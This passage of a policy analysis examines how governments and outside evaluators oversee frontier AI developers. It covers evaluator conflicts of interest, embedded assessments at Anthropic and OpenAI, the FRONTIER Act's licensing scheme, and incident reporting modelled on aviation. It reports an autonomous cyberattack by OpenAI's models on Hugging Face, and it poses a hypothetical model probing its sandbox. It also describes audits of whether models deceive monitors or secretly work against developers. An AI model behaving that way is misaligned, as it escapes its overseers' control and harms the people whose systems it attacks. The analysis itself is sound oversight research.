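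Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would address a real conflict between promoting an industry and testing its products, but that conflict does not explain much of what happened in 2026. The pressure reportedly came from the White House, and the president also directs the departments of Energy, State and War. Only a body outside the executive branch would be out of the White House's reach. Such a body could work for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, but it might find it harder to obtain classified information about weapons.

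The bill's study of relocation is narrower than the debate in Congress. It would have to consider only moving CAISI to another agency within Commerce or making it a separate agency there. The study would also recommend any extra powers for CAISI and how much money it should get. The June draft says that the secretary "may" carry out the study, so the secretary could decline to do it.

### Closeness without conflict in Britain

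AISI is at least as close to its government as CAISI is, and so far this has mostly helped it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. Transformer cites such links as one reason AISI's findings reach other parts of government.

Suppose AISI found a serious flaw in Osprey a week before the prime minister was due to announce that British hospitals would use it. If one person both managed the testers and advised the prime minister, the prime minister would hear of the flaw quickly and from someone who understood it. But that person might also have recommended the hospital deal, and would then have a reason to call the flaw minor or delay the report until after the announcement. Giving the advisory job to someone who does not manage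 the testers would remove that conflict, though the warning would be slower and perhaps less well informed.

AISI was still publishing awkward findings in September 2026, but its legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. It has no founding statute or legal duty to publish, so it depends on ministers continuing to value candid results, including those about AI systems their own departments want to use.

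## Private evaluators, who pays them and who licenses them

Private evaluators do not answer to ministers, so a White House official cannot dismiss their directors or tell them to stop publishing. But most depend in some way on the companies whose models they test. A frontier developer usually chooses its own evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, and often pays for the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

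### How the conflict of interest works

An evaluator can become lenient without anyone asking it to. Suppose Northmoor pays a firm $2 million a year to test Osprey, and a harsh report would make Northmoor 30 percentage points more likely to hire someone else next year. The expected cost of a harsh report to the firm is then $600,000. A lenient report costs the firm money only if Osprey's faults come to light and other clients stop trusting the firm. If there is a 5% chance of that and it would cost the firm $4 million, the expected cost of leniency is $200,000, so the firm does better financially by being lenient.

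A law could remove the $600,000 cost of a harsh report by giving Northmoor no say in who tests Osprey. It could also require someone else to repeat a sample of the firm's tests. If that raised the chance of discovery to 20%, leniency would cost $800,000.

Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is funded by donations and takes no fee from developers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But developers do give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and a company can decline to invite it back.

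### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator's help.

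The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which ran for two years. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the plants' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

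Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

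In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured the pollution itself as well as the paperwork. However, the new system changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how well random assignment of auditors and back-checks would each work without the other. The plants also had a reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them for a bad reading. An honest report on Osprey would put less pressure on Northmoor if no official could act on it.

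An assessment of an AI model is also much harder to repeat than a chimney reading. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about Osprey, and a back-check would not always show whether an error was an honest mistake or a favour to the client.

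### METR inside Anthropic

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators, it said, could see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

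Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may share other information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

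Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after its current review, so an evaluator's freedom to criticise depends partly on how Anthropic judges the evaluator's earlier work.

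Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay, whereas a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

For its earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

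One of those conclusions was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower progress, so METR was evidently willing to publish a finding that was awkward for the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap". That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, though it means readers must trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence for it.

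Readers of Anthropic's safety documents face the same difficulty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the company's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

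Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. The arrangements that followed are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own assignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will examine, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the conditions they accepted. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing the company, but the assessors' own announcements support much of what the magazine reports.

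| Assessor | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed for such assessments |
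| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

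OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived the staff monitoring it, the public would not learn this from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers it deals with, but only within OpenAI's own structure.

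Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable.

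OpenAI can also delay publication. In its September principles for outside assessors, it asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because nobody could exploit that.

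Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said conversations with employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

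The short timetables could matter as much as the restrictions. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave them six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six weeks is much longer than six days, but still short for someone learning how a large company tests its models.

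Goodfire's assignment raises a different problem because the company will help OpenAI debug training runs and improve alignment as well as report on them. This help may make the models safer, but Goodfire would be assessing work it had helped to do.

Both companies reportedly wanted more control than they got. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Public attention and the evaluators' bargaining seem to have improved the terms, but neither the attention nor the evaluators' bargaining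 power is certain to last.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even a generous access agreement is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October, five weeks before it named its assessors, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

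The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not published the investigation, and Korbak's account concerns how he communicated with METR, so he could have broken the rules even though those conversations were part of his job. Whatever the reason, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs has grounds to be cautious with an evaluator. OpenAI's November terms, which specify whom Apollo may speak to and how to confirm what it hears, could reduce that fear by making the rules clear. They also make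 Apollo unlikely to hear anything OpenAI would prefer to keep from it.

### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would make outside checks compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsors the CAISI bill, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Democratic co-sponsors (Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) and two Republican ones (Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin). The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees the same day it was introduced, and it was still there in early September.

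The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by size and adds duties at each tier. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Size | Test | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Annual compliance audit |
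| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

If Northmoor earned $600 million a year, its revenue over 36 months would be $1.8 billion. It would need an annual audit but no IVO, however dangerous Osprey was. Company size is easy to check, and the biggest companies can best afford the cost, but a smaller company with a very capable model would avoid the stricter requirement.

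The annual audit would check whether a company had substantially followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no government licence. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could pay the auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result. The company would receive the report first, then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

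An IVO would have a harder task because it would judge whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. If Northmoor had promised only a weak filter and installed it, an auditor could report full compliance, but an IVO would have to report that the filter was inadequate.

### How a licensed evaluator would work

The Commerce Department would license IVOs through a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. An applicant would submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep up with new technology and how it would recommend corrections. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

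Suppose Northmoor grows into a very large developer and retains an IVO. Northmoor must give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It can impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but these must be narrow and protect its trade secrets and business information. The IVO's report must describe any important limit on its access. The assessment covers Northmoor's internal use of Osprey as well as its release to customers. On paper, this is much better access than OpenAI gave its assessors in November.

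The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and Northmoor at the same time. Once the IVO has submitted a report, Northmoor therefore can't negotiate changes to it before officials see the original. If a report arrives on 1 March with recommended corrections, the deadlines are as follows.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Northmoor tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations (14 days) |
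| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate (7 days later) |
| 31 March | Northmoor sends the under secretary the main findings and that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report (30 days from the start) |

The exchange does not by itself oblige Northmoor to follow the recommendations. The bill leaves the under secretary to decide by rule when corrections become compulsory. But the exchange would create a record of the disagreement that names the IVO.

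If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. This is in addition to its duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The under secretary could order extra assessments at any time, including ones to reproduce an IVO's findings.

Redaction works differently here than under the voluntary agreements. Northmoor could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version, but the under secretary and the attorney general could see the full report on request. The under secretary could also review a redaction that another official thought too broad. Under this rule, an official could have checked whether Anthropic needed to hide most of METR's best evidence.

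An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government about its plan, seriously failed to follow it, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every doubtful point so that nobody can later say they missed one.

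Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a licensed IVO, which would be immune from claims over the catastrophic risks of a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of this, and an IVO that had followed its legal duties could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A hospital group that lost $1 billion could recover nothing from the IVO if no one was killed or seriously injured.

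The case for giving evaluators immunity from liability is that a small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and no sensible organisation would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. But immunity also removes one reason for evaluators to be strict. A cap on damages, or liability only for gross negligence and only up to the limit of an insurance policy, would keep some of that incentive without deterring every organisation from the work.

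### Weak points in the licensing scheme

Compared with the Gujarat experiment, the bill changes less than it seems to. Developers would still hire their own IVOs, so an IVO's next contract would still depend on its client. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing funding, but it does not assign IVOs to developers, create a common fund or set a minimum term for an engagement. The under secretary could have findings reproduced, which resembles a back-check. But auditors in Gujarat knew that a fixed share of their readings would be measured again, whereas an IVO's findings might never be reproduced.

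The threat of losing a licence could partly make up for this, but only if the under secretary is willing to revoke one. With only two or three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an evaluator, so the under secretary might well hesitate. Licensing also gives the government leverage over private evaluators. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who decides whether an IVO keeps its licence, and a commerce secretary who disliked an IVO's findings could presumably replace that official.

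A shortage of qualified evaluators is likely, because many of the few dozen organisations in the field specialise in one kind of test. A strict reading of "independence" might also exclude groups that accept free model use from developers. To protect trade secrets, developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a rule covered whole organisations, five developers would need five different IVOs. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would help. It also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs.

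The shortage could also postpone the whole scheme. A very large developer's duty to retain an IVO begins up to a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, so the first compulsory assessment might be about two years away even if nothing went wrong.

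Another problem is that an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is how the bill defines acceptable protection. Unless the under secretary set the tolerable risk in the minimum requirements for assessments, a private body chosen by the developer would make much of this decision about public values.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

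In September 2026 two policy researchers proposed a system closer to Gujarat's. Their Federation of American Scientists paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits but would not choose their auditors. The paper compares this to financial auditing, in which accredited outside auditors check company accounts under the supervision of an independent board.

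| System | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat's new system | Random assignment | A central pool |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees |

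The proposed fee is opt-in, which is a serious weakness. The developers most likely to join are those that expect to do well, and a company that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave. Congress could fix this by combining the two plans, making assessment compulsory as the FRONTIER Act would and letting the clearinghouse assign the IVOs. Neutral assignment would still need several evaluators capable of each job, because if only one organisation knew how to test for a particular danger, it would get the work regardless.

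Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar, independently managed pool of money, with agreed standards for who qualifies as an assessor. It warns that funding is not enough without professional rules and other checks. A pool could be easier to start than a federal clearinghouse, since companies have already paid into an independently managed AI Safety Fund. But if the pool did nothing but pay evaluators, developers would still control access to their models, which even unpaid evaluators such as METR depend on. The European Union's code of practice deals with part of that problem. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), it calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing.

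Another option is to use federally funded research centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute assess the standards for the government's classified tests of hacking ability. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. They would depend on the Defense Department instead, so using them would guard against commercial pressure but do little about the political pressure that CAISI faced in 2026.

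CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in October 2026 that California is moving towards mandatory audits. Under the state's 2025 statute, a company can comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part in its risk assessments. Mandatory audits would close that gap, but the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on them if Congress passed it. California would also face the same shortage of evaluators as the federal government. If it required audits before enough qualified firms existed, developers would have to compete for the few qualified ones or hire firms that could check paperwork but not test a model.

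## Incident reporting and coordination across government

An evaluator at one AI company may never learn what went wrong at another. American airlines had the same problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that United warned its own pilots, but that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

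### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and at first promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident reported within five days, except for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme anyway. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose contributors believed the agency had manipulated their data or left it out. The FAA also punished pilots who broke its rules, so its promise of immunity could encourage reporting only if pilots trusted the agency to keep it.

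The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost. NASA checks whether each report describes a crime or an accident and, if so, passes it to the authorities with the names included. For all other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter for details, then removes anything that could identify the people involved. NASA sends the reporter's name back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts may not hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

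If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Early alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain. The program's designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The FAA's failed programme and NASA's successful one offered similar immunity, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference in outcome. NASA also gave pilots' and controllers' groups seats on an advisory committee, and the FAA agreed to keep airlines' names out of the database, so these changes may also have contributed.

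At first, one report gave everyone involved in an incident immunity from enforcement. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this immunity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency had completed 324. He said at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. His critics replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters, and that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time.

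The two sides compromised by protecting only the person who files. Under the current terms, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
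- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA cannot use a report as evidence unless it concerns a crime or accident, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. Reporting grew greatly in the decades after the compromise, so it evidently did not depend on immunity for everyone involved. Growth in air travel and online filing may account for some of the increase.

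The reports are much more useful for finding hazards than for measuring them. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most reports and that many similar events go unreported. If reports of near-collisions rose by half in a year, flying might have become more dangerous, or more pilots might have heard of the reporting system. NASA also cannot count the crashes it has prevented.

Anonymity would be harder to provide in an AI version. Removing a pilot's name hides them among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model might identify the company. The aviation approach would suit near misses best. If an engineer at Northmoor saw Osprey probing its sandbox for weaknesses, a report to a body that could not fine the company might help other developers before anyone was hurt. Reports of serious harm would still need to be compulsory, as in aviation,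 where filing with NASA does not replace the reports that other rules require.

### What only a government can coordinate

Companies can share some warnings without government help. Hugging Face contained a July 2026 intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI then found that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible, and published preliminary findings for other defenders, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports.

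That worked because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and knew how to respond. Suppose instead that Northmoor discovers that Osprey can break into a control system used in power grids. Northmoor can tell the manufacturer, but it may not know which utilities use the equipment or whether a hostile state has already found the same flaw. A government can ask its intelligence agencies whether one has, and warn the utilities without revealing how it knows. It can also bring Northmoor and its competitors together to agree on a fix, which their competition lawyers might otherwise advise against.

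Coordination with other states also requires governments, because no company can commit its country to anything. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, argued in December 2026 that no nation can make AI safe alone, since a model released anywhere can create risks everywhere. According to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026), she wanted cooperation to include China, although she also considers Beijing a security risk. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports in a headline that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for AI safety measures. Agreeing on the need does not give the two countries a way to warn each other about a dangerous model. Even close allies struggle to coordinate, as Britain found when the White House asked American companies to hold back their models from AISI.

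### Where a developer reports an AI incident

A developer could face several overlapping reporting duties, which differ most in how soon the developer must report and what powers the recipient has over it.

| Route | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Can the recipient punish the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, the attorney general enforces the law |
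| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, the Commission can fine it |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases | The under secretary would write the rules and license IVOs |
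| Super Intelligence Force (being designed) | Developers to federal officials | "Immediately", with no legal deadline | Not directly, but it works with prosecutors |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadline according to the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

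The attack on Hugging Face exposed gaps in these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not harm followed (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

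The bill might still miss a similar attack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the Hugging Face breach as a loss of human control, because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. A developer that took her view might decide it had nothing to report. A rule that named unauthorised access to other people's computers would leave less doubt about whether to report such an attack.

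Shorter deadlines help only once a developer knows about the problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft of the federal bill allowed 15 days, and the cut to 72 hours would get warnings out sooner. But Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, so even a one-hour deadline could have started too late. Early reports are also likely to be incomplete. The original ASRS rules therefore accepted a short notice within five days and the full account within 15, and an AI law could do the same on a faster schedule.

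GovAI takes it as a sign of gaps in compulsory reporting that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. This is suggestive, but a confidential reporting system can work without the public seeing it. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which should give outsiders a better idea of how many reports it receives.

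California, like aviation, has separated the agency that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, but it does not offer developers anything like the pilots' waiver. It also needs people who can understand the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53, urges the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. GovAI's main complaint about the EU rules is that they do not require an independent outside investigation after a report. If OpenAI's account of an attack left out an important mistake, the AI Office might not find out.

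### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave most federal coordination on AI and hacking to security agencies. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm software flaws, decide which ones need fixing first, and distribute the patches. The order also directed Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.

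A second part of the order, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models cross it. The Commerce Department, whose CAISI already had testing agreements with developers, has only a consulting role.

If Northmoor took part, it could ask whether Osprey was covered. If it was, Northmoor could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The company and the government would choose these partners together. A bank chosen as a partner could use Osprey to find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals got a similar tool. Thirty days is at least twice the notice that outside evaluators usually get, although the government's access period could be as short as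 one day.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But before the end of June, the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a licensing regime in practice, with no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. The delay was partly meant to give officials time to finish their testing framework.

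The 60 days ended on 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot see the threshold or judge whether the agencies finished a usable test on time. The White House's September request about AISI suggests US authorities were testing new models by then, though not necessarily with the new benchmark.

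### An accord without penalties

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and prevent it from hacking systems unintentionally
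- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord raises the possibility that some of its measures will later become law, but it creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

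The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December officials and the six companies (with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place) agreed on some. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the year. Each must also have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

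Setting a date makes a broken promise easier to spot, because from 1 January journalists and legislators can ask each company to name its auditor. But the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire one on 31 December and let it do very little for a year. Each company would also choose its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove.

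### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027.

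The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyberattacks, biological risks and the control of models. It also put Michael in charge of designing a channel for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

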